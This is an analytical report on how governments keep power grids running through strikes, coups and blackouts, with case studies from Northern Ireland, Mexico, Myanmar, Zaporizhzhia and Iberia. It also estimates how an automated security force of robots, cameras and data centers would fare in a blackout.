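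The government decided not to send in the troops. The power-sharing executive collapsed after two weeks, and the strike ended while the grid was heading for a total blackout. Afterward, the army looked into training soldiers for every vital job in the power stations and on the grid. Its preliminary view was that this would take at least two years and might still not be enough.

Soldiers did take over part of the petrol supply on May 27, when they occupied a refinery, a fuel terminal and filling stations. The refinery workers refused to start their shift with the army there. Nobody could pump fuel into the tankers until late afternoon, because the standby generator was hard to operate, and staff without technical knowledge had trouble telling the fuels apart. The soldiers then delivered petrol through the night. Such improvisation can work for petrol because a late or wrong delivery affects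 only one customer, whereas a mistake in a power station can affect the whole grid.

### Plans for the next strike

Loyalists called another strike in May 1977, but this time most of the power station workers stayed at work and the strike failed. The government had specialist troops in Northern Ireland within a day of the strike starting but never sent them into the power stations. According to the Northern Ireland Office's *Lessons from the Strike* (1977), the troops kept out of sight while the police concentrated on protecting workers from intimidation.

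Sending troops into power stations might have caused the blackout it was meant to prevent, because the workers had made it clear that they would not work alongside troops. According to a government paper, the *Brief for Secretary of State* (1977), troops were to enter only after supply had fallen below a tolerable level and everyone except the managers had left. The troops would then have needed up to 24 hours to get to know the equipment, and even then could have supplied little more than half of normal spring demand.

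Officials thought the troops "could not do the job at all" without the senior managers. They suggested preparing soldiers with manuals, mock-ups and practice at power stations in Great Britain. This training could have made the troops more useful, but it would not have replaced the managers' knowledge of their own plants.

By 1986, the plan for electricity called for 455 specialist and 550 ordinary servicemen, with 14 days' notice. Innes (1986) warned in *Contingency Planning* that the plan would work only if enough technical staff and managers remained to operate the control and switching equipment. He expected the military effort across all essential services to last no more than about three weeks and to provide only a "spartan" service.

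Northern Ireland had about 1.6 million people at the time. The same ratio in the United States today would mean over 200,000 servicemen. That is more than the country's roughly 190,000 energy workers, and about a sixth of its active-duty military. Modern plants need fewer people for each unit of electricity, so the number needed would probably be lower. But a government that had replaced most of its soldiers with machines might not have even a fraction of that many available.

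Other precedents are more encouraging for a government that wants to use soldiers. Hansard (1979), the record of the British Parliament, lists a 1949 power workers' strike in London among the disputes in which servicemen did civilian work. Power stations then had simpler controls and probably needed more manual labor, which soldiers could learn quickly. The troops in Northern Ireland faced an unusually hostile workforce in a small grid with one dominant power station. A government with many plants and more cooperative managers would have a better chance.

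### Another utility's staff, and retired workers

The Mexican government avoided some of these problems in 2009 by acting before the workers could. On the night of October 10, while Mexico City celebrated the national team's qualification for the World Cup, federal police seized the offices of Luz y Fuerza del Centro, the state-owned electricity distributor for central Mexico. The government dissolved the company, citing its heavy losses. The company had about 40,000 employees and 25 million customers, according to MercoPress' *Mexican government fights waste, inefficiency and takes over energy plant* (2009), though the second figure probably counts people rather than accounts.

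*El gobierno asalta instalaciones de LFC; ordena su extinción* (Castillo, Martínez and colleagues, 2009) reports that police also occupied the company's substations in four neighboring states. This made it harder for employees to switch off feeders in protest, but the police did not have to operate the network for long because a larger state utility, the Federal Electricity Commission, took over the service with its own trained staff. The union called the takeover unconstitutional and said it would not be responsible for any faults, but the government did not reverse its decision, and the commission kept the territory.

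Mexico is the clearest case here of a government successfully replacing an entire electricity workforce, but few governments could copy it. The substitutes, who worked for the commission, already did the same work elsewhere in the country and were not on strike. The government also chose the date. If the substitutes had refused to take part out of solidarity, the police would have held substations they could not run. A ruler facing a nationwide strike may have no second utility to call on.

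Retired workers know the equipment, but they may be unwilling to replace strikers. During a strike at Sri Lanka's state electricity board in 2017, the government asked former employees to come back. A union leader told the Tamil-language newspaper Virakesari that none had. He had an interest in making the strike look united, but it is plausible that many retirees sided with their former colleagues.

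The Sri Lankan army said it had 89 teams ready to help maintain supply if the government asked. The teams were on standby, so this is weak evidence of what they could do. If each team had five people, an illustrative assumption, there would have been about 445 soldiers for the whole country. That might be enough to restart feeders at important sites, but probably not to repair a network of that size for long.

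### Myanmar's striking electricity staff

A government without substitutes may try to force the existing workers back. Myanmar's army seized power on February 1, 2021, and thousands of public employees walked out in protest. *When the lights go out in Myanmar* (Asia Times, 2021) cites local media estimates that 50 to 75 percent of the electricity ministry's staff were on strike that April. The strikers included nearly all the junior staff at the two main dispatch centers, in Yangon and the capital, Naypyidaw.

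The junta sent soldiers to power plants within two weeks of the coup. The Tribune's *Myanmar govt staff halt work; military grapples to curb strike* reported that crowds confronted them because people thought the army would cut the power to make arrests at night. A regime may therefore want the ability to cut power as much as a steady supply. The Irrawaddy's *Myanmar Energy and Electricity Staff Pressured to End Strike* (2021) reported that about 150 striking employees of the state generation company said in March that they had received phone calls threatening them with suspension and prosecution.

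The ministry also began dismissing strikers. This may have frightened others into returning, but it risked losing trained people permanently. A former adviser to the ministry told Asia Times that the dismissals could weaken its ability to operate the grid. By late July, the junta was appealing for engineers to come forward because it was short of staff to manage utilities, according to the Taipei Times (2021). It still continued to punish strikers. Frontier Myanmar's *Striking civil servants still face regime’s wrath, 18 months on* describes blacklists that kept them from finding other jobs or traveling.

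Myanmar's grid did not collapse permanently, even though at least half of the ministry's staff were reportedly absent. The country had nationwide blackouts on March 5 and March 31, but nobody has established that the strike caused them, and electricity shortages were common before the coup. Hydropower, which supplied 60 percent of the country's electricity in 2020, may have helped keep the grid running, since dams can run with few people and need no fuel deliveries.

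Electricity supply remained poor in the longer run. Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster, later reported that factories near Yangon were cutting back for lack of power. The strike is only part of the explanation. Bociaga's *Lights off in Myanmar* describes how the missing staff made it harder to maintain the grid and collect payments, but many customers were also refusing to pay their bills and resistance fighters had destroyed power cables in some areas. The junta stayed in power despite these problems, but its soldiers could use their rifles without grid power. An automated security force could not have operated through the same shortages as easily.

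### Nuclear plants under occupation

Russian troops took over the Chornobyl nuclear site in Ukraine on February 24, 2022. The Ukrainian staff on duty kept working for almost four weeks before about half of them could go home, according to Power Technology. Other Ukrainian employees then replaced those who left. The site's reactors had closed years earlier, so the staff were keeping it safe rather than generating electricity. Even without threats, they had a strong reason to keep working, because neglecting the site could have harmed them and people living nearby.

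The much larger Zaporizhzhia plant, which Russian forces captured on March 4, 2022, is a longer test of coercion. Before the war, it had six working reactors and about 11,500 employees. By early 2024, 4,500 people were working there for Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, according to the Stimson Center's *The Enduring Risk of Human Error at the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant*. The plant's managers later told the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, that they had about 5,000 staff and 800 vacancies. The mayor of the nearby town of Enerhodar, a Ukrainian official, put the staff at just over 2,000 (NikVesti's *The staff of the ZNPP was reduced from 11 to 2,000 people*).

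The occupiers used severe pressure to keep workers. The Ukrainian human rights group Truth Hounds counted at least 78 power plant employees the occupiers had detained and abused, including with electric shocks. One employee died from a beating in a police station after refusing to cooperate. Still, 2,500 employees refused to sign contracts with Rosatom, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant left with just 22 reactor operators*.

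Energoatom, the plant's Ukrainian owner, says it once had 159 licensed reactor operators. Of these, 122 left and 15 refused the contracts, leaving the 22 in the headline. Energoatom therefore appears to be counting only the original operators, not anyone Russia has brought in or trained since. That would help explain why the plant's managers say they have enough authorized operators for reactors that are shut down.

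It is also unclear how many operators the plant needs. Viacheslav Huba of Energoatom said that for six reactors, at least three licensed operators must always be on shift. If he meant three in total, then at five people per position the plant would need a minimum of about 15, and 22 would be enough. If he meant three per reactor, it would need about 90. Huba called the shortage severe, so he probably meant three per reactor.

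Neither side is neutral, and outside checks have not settled the dispute. IAEA inspectors confirmed in early 2024 that staffing in three of the six units met the plant's requirements, according to Nuclear Engineering International. But the Ukrainian Nuclear Society has since accused IAEA head Rafael Grossi of playing down the shortage, as reported in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian industry group challenges Grossi's assessment of staffing crisis*.

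Russia has been training replacement staff for the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. The plant's training center had only 119 instructors in early 2024, down from 260, but 944 employees took courses in maintenance and repair in 2025, and managers planned to train 1,100 in 2026 (Nuclear Engineering International's *Russia weighs grid link for ZNPP*). Russia's nuclear regulator has also issued ten-year operating licenses for two of the reactors, and the plant's director expects the other four to be licensed by the end of 2027, Nuclear Engineering International reports. The regulator answers to the government that seized the plant, so its licenses are not independent assessments.

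The replacements have not yet shown that they can run the Zaporizhzhia plant while it is generating electricity. The IAEA reported that by mid-2025 the plant had generated none for almost three years. Staffing is only one possible reason. The plant lost its main source of cooling water when the Kakhovka dam broke in 2023, and by 2025 only one of its ten prewar power lines was working. Even in shutdown, the staff have to handle emergencies. *Outages Rising at Zaporizhzhia Power Plant* (Rostampour, 2026) reports that the plant lost its outside power supply three times in the first eight days of August 2026 and had to run its safety systems on diesel generators.

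Guards can keep an operator at his desk, but they may not be able to tell whether he is doing the job well. If a pump fails, a supervisor who doesn't know the plant can't easily tell whether the cause was sabotage, a mistake or ordinary wear. Software that compares each action with the operating procedures could help a ruler catch some deliberate errors. It would be less useful in an unusual emergency, when the operator may have good reason to depart from them.

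### Which jobs transfer quickly?

Switching healthy feeders back on is probably the easiest job to hand over. Police helped officials do it in Haryana, and army engineers seem to have done much the same in Jammu. A substitute needs access to the substation, a diagram of the network and some way to check that nobody is working on the line. A ruthless government might skip that check and accept the danger to repair crews. Police and soldiers also need little training to deliver diesel, guard substations and drive repair crews.

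Lineworkers from another region already know how to replace a pole or splice a cable. They mainly need maps, spare parts and someone to tell them which lines are live, so US utilities can lend each other crews after storms. Military electricians could do some of the same work, particularly on ordinary low-voltage equipment. But line repair is hard for beginners to pick up, so a government could not turn infantry soldiers into lineworkers after a strike had begun.

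Dispatching skills are more specific to one site, since even experienced dispatchers need months to learn a new control room. But each control room needs so few dispatchers that a government could train loyal people in advance or persuade enough of the existing staff to stay.

Substitutes can unload coal, clean filters and read gauges under supervision, but starting a large unit after a shutdown requires knowledge of that plant's layout, faults and repairs, which its drawings may not show. Newcomers learn these things from the managers and senior technicians, so the British plans failed at the planning stage when those people threatened to leave. Reactor operators are the hardest to replace. Huba says their work takes about ten years of training, and a mistake could contaminate the area around the plant.

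Keeping every lineworker and plant hand at work might be impossible in a large strike, so a ruler would most need to win over the few hundred managers, dispatchers and senior technicians who could make substitutes far more useful. The ruler would have to secure their cooperation before sending in the army. In Northern Ireland, the prospect of troops was enough to turn middle managers against the plan to use them.

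An automated security force would make power workers harder to replace in some ways. Drones and cameras could guard a substation or watch its staff, but they could not close a manual switch or repair a generator. A government that replaced its soldiers with machines would also lose many of the army engineers and electricians it could once send to power stations, unless it kept them on.

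## How much power does an automated security force use, and what fails first in a blackout?

A force with 100,000 robots, 10 million cameras, a national mobile network and one large data center might use about 580 megawatts, just over 1 percent of the electricity in a country that uses 50,000 megawatts on average. In a blackout, cameras without batteries stop working at once, many mobile sites fail within hours, and data centers can usually run on generators for half a day or longer. The force would therefore lose most of its cameras and radio links well before its data center shut down.

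### Estimating the load

The estimate multiplies the number of devices by the average power each one draws. All the inputs are assumed round numbers, which a reader can replace with figures for a particular country. A mobile site is a mast or rooftop with antennas and radio equipment that connect phones, drones and robots to the network.

| Equipment | Number | Average power of each | Total (MW) | Share |
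|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 100,000 | 300 W | 30 | 5% |
| Cameras | 10 million | 10 W | 100 | 17% |
| Mobile sites | 50,000 | 3 kW | 150 | 26% |
| Data center | 1 | 300 MW | 300 | 52% |
| Total | | | 580 | 100% |

The data center uses the most power, and its size affects the total much more than the number of robots does. If it drew 1 gigawatt instead of 300 megawatts, the total would rise to 1,280 megawatts, or 2.6 percent of the country's electricity, and the data center would account for 78 percent of the total. A government would need a million robots to use as much power as the 300-megawatt data center.

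The 300 watts per robot is an average over the whole day. A robot that spends 60 percent of its time on patrol and uses 400 watts while patrolling needs 240 watts on average. If its charger loses a fifth of the energy it takes in, the charger draws an average of 300 watts.

The mobile network's power use is the hardest to attribute to the force, because the public uses the network too. If the force accounted for a fifth of the network's use, its share would be 30 megawatts instead of 150, and the total would fall to 460 megawatts. But a mobile site uses much of its power just to provide coverage, so the government would still have to keep the whole site running to reach a single drone.

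If the data center does nothing but serve the cameras, its 300 megawatts comes to 30 watts of computing per camera. Cameras that analyzed their own video would need less central computing, but each would draw more from the street's power supply.

The same 580 megawatts would be a larger share of the load on a smaller grid. Just before the blackout of April 28, 2025, it would have been 2.3 percent of Spain's load and almost 10 percent of Portugal's, which was 5,900 megawatts according to Digital Substation. A country of Portugal's size would need fewer cameras and masts, though its data center might not be proportionally smaller.

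### Why such a small load is hard to protect

A single large power station could supply all this equipment if it were in one place. The data center is on one site, usually with its own substation, so a utility can give it priority fairly easily. The other 280 megawatts of demand are spread across ordinary feeders that also supply homes and shops.

Suppose the country has 50,000 feeders, each carrying an average of 1 megawatt. If the equipment is spread evenly, each feeder supplies 200 cameras, two robots and one mobile site. Together they draw 5.6 kilowatts, about half a percent of the feeder's load. To keep them running, the utility has to supply nearly 180 times as much power as they use.

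During a shortage, control rooms generally cut customers off a whole feeder at a time, so a government that spared every feeder with a camera on it would have almost nothing left to cut. Electricity meters with remote switches could help, since the utility could disconnect homes and leave the cameras on, but these switches would be no use after a grid collapse.

Concentrating the computing also creates a risk, because one failure at the data center could stop the analysis of video from the whole country, while a power cut on one street disables only a few hundred cameras. Splitting the computing among several sites would reduce this risk but leave more sites to supply and maintain.

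### Spain and Portugal without power

The Iberian blackout tested much of this equipment in two countries at once. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* calls it the most severe in Europe in over 20 years. Spain's energy and competition regulator (CNMC, 2026) maintained that the system already had the rules and mechanisms to guarantee supply, so the grid that collapsed was not especially primitive.

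Restoration took about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Some accounts put the blackout at around ten hours, probably because operators reconnected many customers before they had restored the whole transmission grid. By 15:30, three hours after the collapse, operators had eight separate live networks running in Spain, according to Power Peak Digest. These let them partly reconnect the country to the rest of Europe.

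Mobile networks failed much more slowly than the grid. TelecomLead's *Power supply now the decisive battleground for mobile network resilience* reports that Ookla, a company that measures network performance, found that smaller sites with little battery backup began to fail within 30 minutes. At the worst point, more than half of mobile users across large parts of Spain had no signal, according to Ookla data published by GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association.

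Ookla's first analysis, quoted in TelecomTV's *Iberian outage highlights power security challenges for network operators*, put the peak of the disruption in mid-afternoon, as backup batteries ran down. Ookla's later figures for Portugal put it six to eight hours after the power failed. Both are consistent with a battery life of a few hours that varies widely between sites.

Operators with better backup power did much better. At the peak of the outage in Portugal, MEO customers were half as likely to lose service as NOS customers and a sixth as likely as Digi customers, The Portugal News (2025) reports. MEO had invested heavily in batteries, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Iberian Blackout Highlights Gaps in Telecom Network Resiliency* (2025). At another operator, more than 90 percent of subscribers lost service for over 24 hours, about twice as long as Portugal's grid took to recover.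 According to GSMA's *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, generators and energy-saving network settings also helped keep sites on the air.

An automated force could take advantage of these differences if its robots could use every operator's network. CNMC recommends preparing to let customers switch to another operator's network in an emergency. Sweden needed more than two years to make this possible, so a government would have to do the work before a blackout.

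### Emergency communications

Portugal Resident's *Future power blackouts* quotes Portugal's telecoms regulator, Anacom, as saying that access to the emergency number was severely restricted on fixed lines but continued wherever at least one mobile network was available.

The blackout also disrupted communications between the emergency services and the authorities. Within three days, the government ordered a study on urgently replacing SIRESP, the country's emergency radio network, according to Lusa (2025). The order suggests officials thought the network had performed poorly, but it doesn't show how many police radios failed or for how long.

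SIRESP uses TETRA, a radio standard for emergency services. INESC TEC's *The blackout that left millions unreachable across the Iberian Peninsula* explains that SIRESP handsets, like mobile phones, communicate through base stations on the ground. So even a fully charged police radio loses the network when the base station loses power, although users can usually talk directly between TETRA handsets over short distances.

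Spain's TETRA networks may have done better. A personal blog post, *Power outage*, claims that they kept working because they had contracts for generators for up to five days. The post is weak evidence, but a government could plausibly give police radio more backup power than a commercial phone network has.

### Data centers and their fuel

Data centers in both countries switched to backup power and kept running. Shreedhar, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, explain that batteries carry the load until the generators start, and that the industry's main standard requires enough fuel for 12 hours at the site's design load. A Spanish data center that had only that much fuel, ran at full load and received no fuel delivery would have shut down about four hours before the grid returned. At half load, the fuel would last nearly twice as long.

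Twelve hours is often not enough. Shreedhar and colleagues list eight major grid disturbances, four of which (in Italy, Texas, Ukraine and Iberia) left some customers without power for longer than that.

The internet's central equipment stayed on during the blackout and still worked for people who could reach it, but many users lost their connections. Hohlfeld reports in *When the Lights Went Out* that traffic at four large exchange points, where networks pass data to each other, fell by 33 to 70 percent within minutes and then settled at normal nighttime levels. In a similar blackout, an automated security force's data center would have plenty of spare capacity but little video to analyze.

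Backup generators can also fail. Hours into the blackout, the diesel generators at one major data center began to fail, and parts of the building lost power. Hohlfeld and his colleagues found that this failure disturbed global internet routing more than the national blackout had. A ruler who kept all his computing in one building would be taking a similar risk.

Fuel deliveries also depended on electricity. CNMC's *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas incidente* reports that refineries stopped, many loading systems at fuel terminals failed, and filling stations without backup power couldn't run their pumps. Spain did not run short of fuel, and it keeps enough in reserve for at least 92 days. But CNMC warns that a longer power cut could have stopped these reserves from reaching users, because some sites along the supply chain had no generators and some generators could run for only a limited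 time.

The telecom failures then slowed the grid's recovery. CNMC found that communication problems between the organizations running the electricity system complicated restoring supply. The same telecom failure could therefore cut communications for both an automated force and the energy workers trying to restore its power.

Spain's government has since planned a minimum backup power standard, which it expected to approve by the end of 2026. According to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *Óscar López anuncia que el Gobierno obligará a mantener la cobertura móvil* (2026), operators would have to maintain mobile coverage for 75 percent of the population for four hours in a blackout by the third year. Facilities that serve several regions would need 12 hours of backup, and control centers whose failure could affect the whole country would need 24.

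Four hours is a quarter of the time it took to restore Spain's grid. CNMC also pointed out that a target based on population could leave rural areas without backup. The rule exempts national security and defense networks, so a government could set a much higher standard for its own equipment, but only on the networks it controls.

### When each part of the force would stop

The table applies this evidence to an automated security force in a nationwide blackout. The rows for cameras and robots are assumptions, because the Iberian data don't cover them.

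| Equipment | Backup power | When it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Street cameras | Often none | At once |
| Robots on patrol | Their own batteries | Within 2.5 hours |
| Mobile sites | Batteries, some generators | From about 30 minutes to many hours |
| Robots on standby | Their own batteries | Within 20 hours |
| Police radio | Batteries and generators | After hours or possibly days |
| Data centers | Batteries, then generators | After 12 hours or more, unless a generator fails |

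The robot figures are based on a 1-kilowatt-hour battery, which would last 2.5 hours at 400 watts, or 20 hours if the robot stood still and used 50 watts. Few robots would have a full battery when the power failed, because some would be on patrol and others still charging. If their charge levels were evenly spread and they all started patrolling at once, 40 percent would stop within the first hour and 80 percent within two.

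A commander could make the batteries last longer by sending out a tenth of the robots at a time and switching the rest off completely. If the robots had half a charge on average, each group of 10,000 would last about an hour and a quarter, and the ten groups in turn would last about 12 hours. The force would have only 10,000 robots on the street at a time, but it could keep them there for most of a blackout as long as Portugal's.

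A robot can also stop being useful long before its battery runs out. If it needs instructions from a data center, then:

useful time = the shortest of (battery time, radio time, data center time)

Suppose a robot has 2.5 hours of charge, the nearest mobile site has one hour of battery, and the data center has 12 hours of fuel. The robot is useful for one hour. Another hour of battery at the mobile site would double that time, but quadrupling the data center's fuel would not change it. The equipment between the mobile site and the data center also needs power. Héctor Esteban González, a telecommunications engineer quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), makes this point about ordinary phone messages, which need every node on the path to be working.

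The robots would cause another problem when the power returned. Under the assumptions above, a charging robot draws 750 watts, and normally only 40 percent of the robots are charging at any time. After a long blackout, nearly all of them would need to charge at once, raising their load from 30 megawatts to 75. That is a small load for a healthy national grid but a large one for the small live networks that operators build during a black start. The government would have to stagger the charging or slow the restart.

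### How human police compare

Human police lose much of the same equipment. They can't call headquarters if the radio network is down or look up a name if the database is out of reach, and their cars eventually need fuel from pumps that have stopped. When the power failed in Loharu, Haryana, police worked by the light of their phones.

Police officers in a blackout can still see, speak, make arrests and follow the orders they received that morning. They can send a messenger or walk back to the station for new ones. They need food and rest, but neither requires much electricity. A police force becomes slower and less coordinated in a blackout, while robots that depend on a data center stop doing anything useful.

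Robots with enough software on board could, like officers, continue a patrol, guard a door or return to a dock without a radio link until their batteries ran out. A ruler might hesitate to allow this, because nobody could correct or recall an armed robot that was out of contact. Designing the robots to stop whenever they lost the link would give him more control over them but make the force more vulnerable to a failed mast.

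A blackout also weakens protesters, because they can't easily organize by phone and any crowd is harder to direct in the dark. A weakened security force might still be enough against them for a few hours.

### The Caracas power cut of January 2026

On January 3, 2026, the power failed in part of Caracas while US forces raided the city and captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro. President Trump said that most of the city's lights had gone out because of "a certain expertise that we have," which many people took to mean a cyberattack, according to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*.

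There is good evidence of physical damage. According to Airwars (2026), a group that tracks harm to civilians in war, the state electricity company Corpoelec said the attack had severely damaged two substations, Panamericana and Escuela Militar, and put four 69-kilovolt lines out of service. CyberScoop reports that videos, photographs and accounts from the city show significant damage to at least three substations. Experts who reviewed this material said the damage could explain the power cut without any cyberattack.

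The evidence that a cyberattack caused the blackout comes mostly from US officials. *Cyberattack in Venezuela demonstrated precision of U.S. capabilities* (Barnes and Kurmanaev, New York Times, 2026) cites officials briefed on the operation who said that a cyberattack had turned off the power and that the Pentagon could also let it come back on. According to SecurityWeek, officials also said that cyberattacks had disrupted air defense radars. These officials may well know what happened, but they have an interest in making US capabilities look impressive.

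Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) cites former officials and cybersecurity experts who thought the power cuts looked like the work of military hackers. An expert in Briefly's excerpts from the Axios report pointed out that the blackouts happened only in areas where the operation took place. Strikes on selected substations could have produced the same pattern, so it doesn't help much to distinguish hacking from strikes. US Cyber Command said it was "proud to support" the operation, which suggests some cyber role but not necessarily an attack on the grid.

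Fortune (2026) went further, attributing the blackout to manipulated control systems rather than bombed towers or severed lines. The damaged substations make that hard to accept as a full explanation. Both methods could have played a part if, for example, hackers opened breakers before the substations were struck. *Layered Ambiguity*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, concludes that what the cyber operations achieved remains fundamentally ambiguous. Matching the substations' switching records with the times of the explosions could settle much of the question.

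Whatever its cause, the power cut was local and came when the attackers needed it. It is unclear how much it contributed to the raid, since the US forces had overwhelming military strength anyway. Against an automated security force, a similar cut could switch off the cameras in one district within a second, and mobile sites with small batteries might fail half an hour later. Four hours of backup power could be enough to keep both running through a short raid if the attackers didn't destroy the equipment, though it would be far too little for a blackout like Spain's.

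## Can security sites and data centers run without the public grid?

A well-equipped police headquarters or data center can run without the public grid for hours or days on batteries and diesel generators, and for much longer with its own power plant. A crew of about 45 could probably run a gas plant large enough for a 300-megawatt data center. Supplying millions of cameras and thousands of radio masts over private lines would take thousands of people. All these sites would still need fuel or spare parts from outside.

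### From the first voltage dip to reconnection

Equipment at the site detects a grid failure when the voltage or frequency leaves a set range. A data center then runs on an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), usually a set of batteries with fast electronics. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes central UPS units of 2 to 5 megawatts and small ones of 3 to 4 kilowatts inside the computer racks. Other sites use a heavy flywheel that keeps a generator turning while a diesel engine starts.

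This step can happen with no one present, but people have to replace the batteries before they wear out. During power-cut exercises at US military bases, some old batteries failed or ran down unexpectedly, according to MIT News' *Power-outage exercises strengthen the resilience of US bases*. When that happened in a communications room, phones and computers stopped working.

The diesel generators usually start within a minute. Before they supply power, a switch has to disconnect the site from the grid, or electricity would flow into the lines outside and could electrocute a repair crew. This protection can fail. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) includes the utility's preliminary finding that one data center fed power back into the fault on a broken line during a disturbance in Virginia in July 2026.

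A generator that has sat idle for months may not start. *JB McGuire-Dix-Lakehurst Pulls the Plug* (Stapleton, 2020) describes how a New Jersey base cut its power in 2020 and generators ran at only some buildings, though some of the others may never have had one. *Cutting the Cord to Test Energy Resilience* (Beehler and Surash, 2020) reports that critical systems at some Army bases failed to start or stopped within an hour, and attributes this to poor maintenance and generators that ran with too little load. When a generator fails, a mechanic has to come and may need a part that isn't on site.

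Even a generator that starts may not power the right equipment. Base electricians had often left air conditioning off the emergency circuits, so computer rooms overheated and the computers shut down.

A site disconnected from the grid also has to keep its own frequency steady, which is hard because so few machines share the load. Suppose three 2-megawatt diesel generators share a 4.5-megawatt load equally, and the rotating parts of each store enough energy to supply its full output for one second. If one fails, the other two are 1.5 megawatts short, and the frequency falls by 60 × 1.5 ÷ (2 × 4), or about 11 Hz each second. That is more than 40 times as fast as in Denholm and colleagues' example of a large grid losing a power plant.

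The two remaining generators can supply only 4 megawatts, so the controls must disconnect at least half a megawatt almost at once, unless a battery supplies the difference. Engineers have to decide beforehand which building loses power. Solar panels need special inverters to work without a grid, because ordinary ones follow an existing grid and shut off when it disappears.

As the outage goes on, someone has to bring diesel, change filters and add oil. Some generators in the base exercises stopped because nobody refueled or serviced them. A real blackout would make refueling harder, since fuel terminals may also lose power, as happened in Spain.

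Before reconnecting, a site has to match the grid's voltage, frequency and timing. Battery systems usually do this automatically after a brief disturbance, but flywheel systems typically need a person to transfer the load back. Large sites also have to reconnect gradually, in coordination with the grid's dispatchers, because a sudden rise in demand could disrupt the grid again.

### What US bases learned by cutting their own power

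In February 2017, the US Army ordered its bases to be able to supply critical missions with energy and water for at least 14 days, according to the Army's *Army pursuing 14-day energy, water independence for installations*. Congress has since set a target for all the armed forces that critical missions have power 99.9 percent of the time by the end of 2030, according to the Belfer Center's *The Hidden Security Challenge* (2026). That allows just under nine hours without power a year. The law also directs the military to favor permanent power sources over emergency generators.

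The military was still falling short of this target in 2024, according to the Atlantic Council's *Dissolving the Fence* (2025). The U.S. Army's *The Push for Resilient Army Installations* acknowledges that, with few exceptions, Army bases rely on commercial suppliers. Beehler and Surash counted more than 1,100 energy and water outages at Army bases in one year, lasting about 20 hours on average.

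The military tests a base's backup power by cutting off its outside supply, in what it calls a black start exercise. Despite the name, the exercise isn't meant to restart a grid. Each military department must hold at least five a year through fiscal year 2032, according to *USACE Black Start Exercise Brings Light to Readiness* (Gest, 2025). Researchers from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory have run such exercises at 33 bases, each lasting up to 15 hours.

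Some bases tested their generators every month but still didn't know what would happen in an outage. Gest explains that staff ran the engines for a few minutes without fully disconnecting the building from the grid, so nobody noticed which equipment had no backup supply. Many of these faults were easy to fix once found.

Other problems began outside the building. At some bases, drinking water ran out, sewage overflowed or communication towers lost power. Day care centers closed, and soldiers had to leave work to collect their children. The mechanics who maintain an automated force's generators might have to leave for the same reason.

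Some military bases have kept operating when cut off from the public grid. An ice storm in 2009 left Fort Knox in Kentucky without power for ten days, and the base and its utility then made backup power a priority. In a 2018 exercise, the base's microgrid automatically started a series of diesel and gas generators. A year later, the base ran on them for two hours with all six substations cut off, and the system also worked in two real outages the next month. At Fort McCoy in Wisconsin, security and emergency services kept full coverage throughout an exercise, according to *Fort McCoy holds Black Start exercise*, published by DVIDS, the US military's media service. Both accounts come from the military, but they suggest that a prepared base can handle a short outage.

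Running without the grid for two weeks is much harder. The U.S. Army's *Fort Stewart-Hunter Army Airfield goes dark for Black Start* (2026) describes an exercise in Georgia that tested the base's ability to operate for eight hours without outside power. Eight hours is about 2 percent of two weeks, too short to show whether fuel deliveries would continue or how many engines would break down. The base had prepared for over a year, testing one circuit at each of its two sites every month, but a crew still had to get a generator working again during the exercise.

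These exercises are also weak evidence of how bases would fare in a walkout, because base staff, utilities and military engineers all wanted them to succeed. Gest reports that private utilities often volunteered to disconnect and reconnect bases in the middle of the night. A government might not get that help during a strike.

The Army plans to put microgrids at all 130 of its bases by 2035, according to Microgrid Knowledge's *‘Bliss’ful Resilience*. Microgrids could make better use of existing generators. These usually run separately, according to Yousef's *Integrating Backup Generators as a Virtual Power Plant*, so one building can have power to spare while the next has none.

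The Department of Defense's *Energy Resilience and Conservation Investment Program* (2025) lists $684 million for 14 energy and water resilience projects in fiscal year 2026, including $124 million for one at Cape Cod Space Force Station.

Staffing the microgrids may be harder than funding them. MIT News reports that each one is highly customized and complicated to operate. SERDP-ESTCP, the Defense Department's environmental and energy research programs, describe a project to train more than 600 people because the workforce has had comparatively little support. The military is developing over 70 microgrids, so the project would train about nine people for each, including beginners.

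Upkeep is another weakness. *Installation Maintenance* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that the armed services fund only about 80 percent of their facilities' maintenance needs. The backlog had reached an estimated $285 billion in fiscal year 2025. Most of that is for things other than generators, but if the services postpone repairs to their buildings, they may well postpone repairs to generators they rarely use.

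### Virginia's data centers leave the grid

On July 10, 2024, a grid fault in Virginia tested data centers' backup power on a much larger scale. A lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic equipment tried three times at each end to switch the line back on, and the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, each time for less than a tenth of a second.

Many data centers typically switch to backup power after three such dips within a minute and stay on it until somebody reconnects them by hand. About 1,500 megawatts of load left the grid that evening. NERC found that 1,260 megawatts of it left at the third dip and did not return for hours. The load came from about 60 connection points at 25 to 30 substations, according to Bauer's *Data Center Event* (2025).

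A larger transfer followed on July 22, 2026, when a wire pulled out of its sleeve on another 230-kilovolt line. Dominion, the local utility, said in August that it thought badly tightened bolts had made the sleeve overheat, but it had not finished its investigation. Data centers drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to backup within half a minute. Losing that load raised the grid's voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts of load to drop off the grid about a minute later. PJM puts the overall drop at about 3,800 megawatts, the largest of its kind it has seen.

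Neither event did serious harm. In 2026, PJM's operators reduced generation and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes. The data centers returned to the grid within half an hour. The frequency rose only to 60.092 Hz because the grid was large. A 300-megawatt data center disconnecting from an isolated grid of Portugal's size would raise the frequency by about 0.3 Hz each second, assuming four seconds of stored energy. Governors could probably stop that rise, but perhaps not if several data centers disconnected at once.

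Data centers tend to disconnect from the grid at the same time because, according to Power Magazine, companies copied the same protection designs from campus to campus, with settings that made sense for each site on its own. Emanuel Bernabeu of PJM thinks the sites disconnect too early. NERC has to submit its first mandatory standards for such loads by the end of 2026, but it expects to wait until 2027 to require them to stay connected through brief disturbances.

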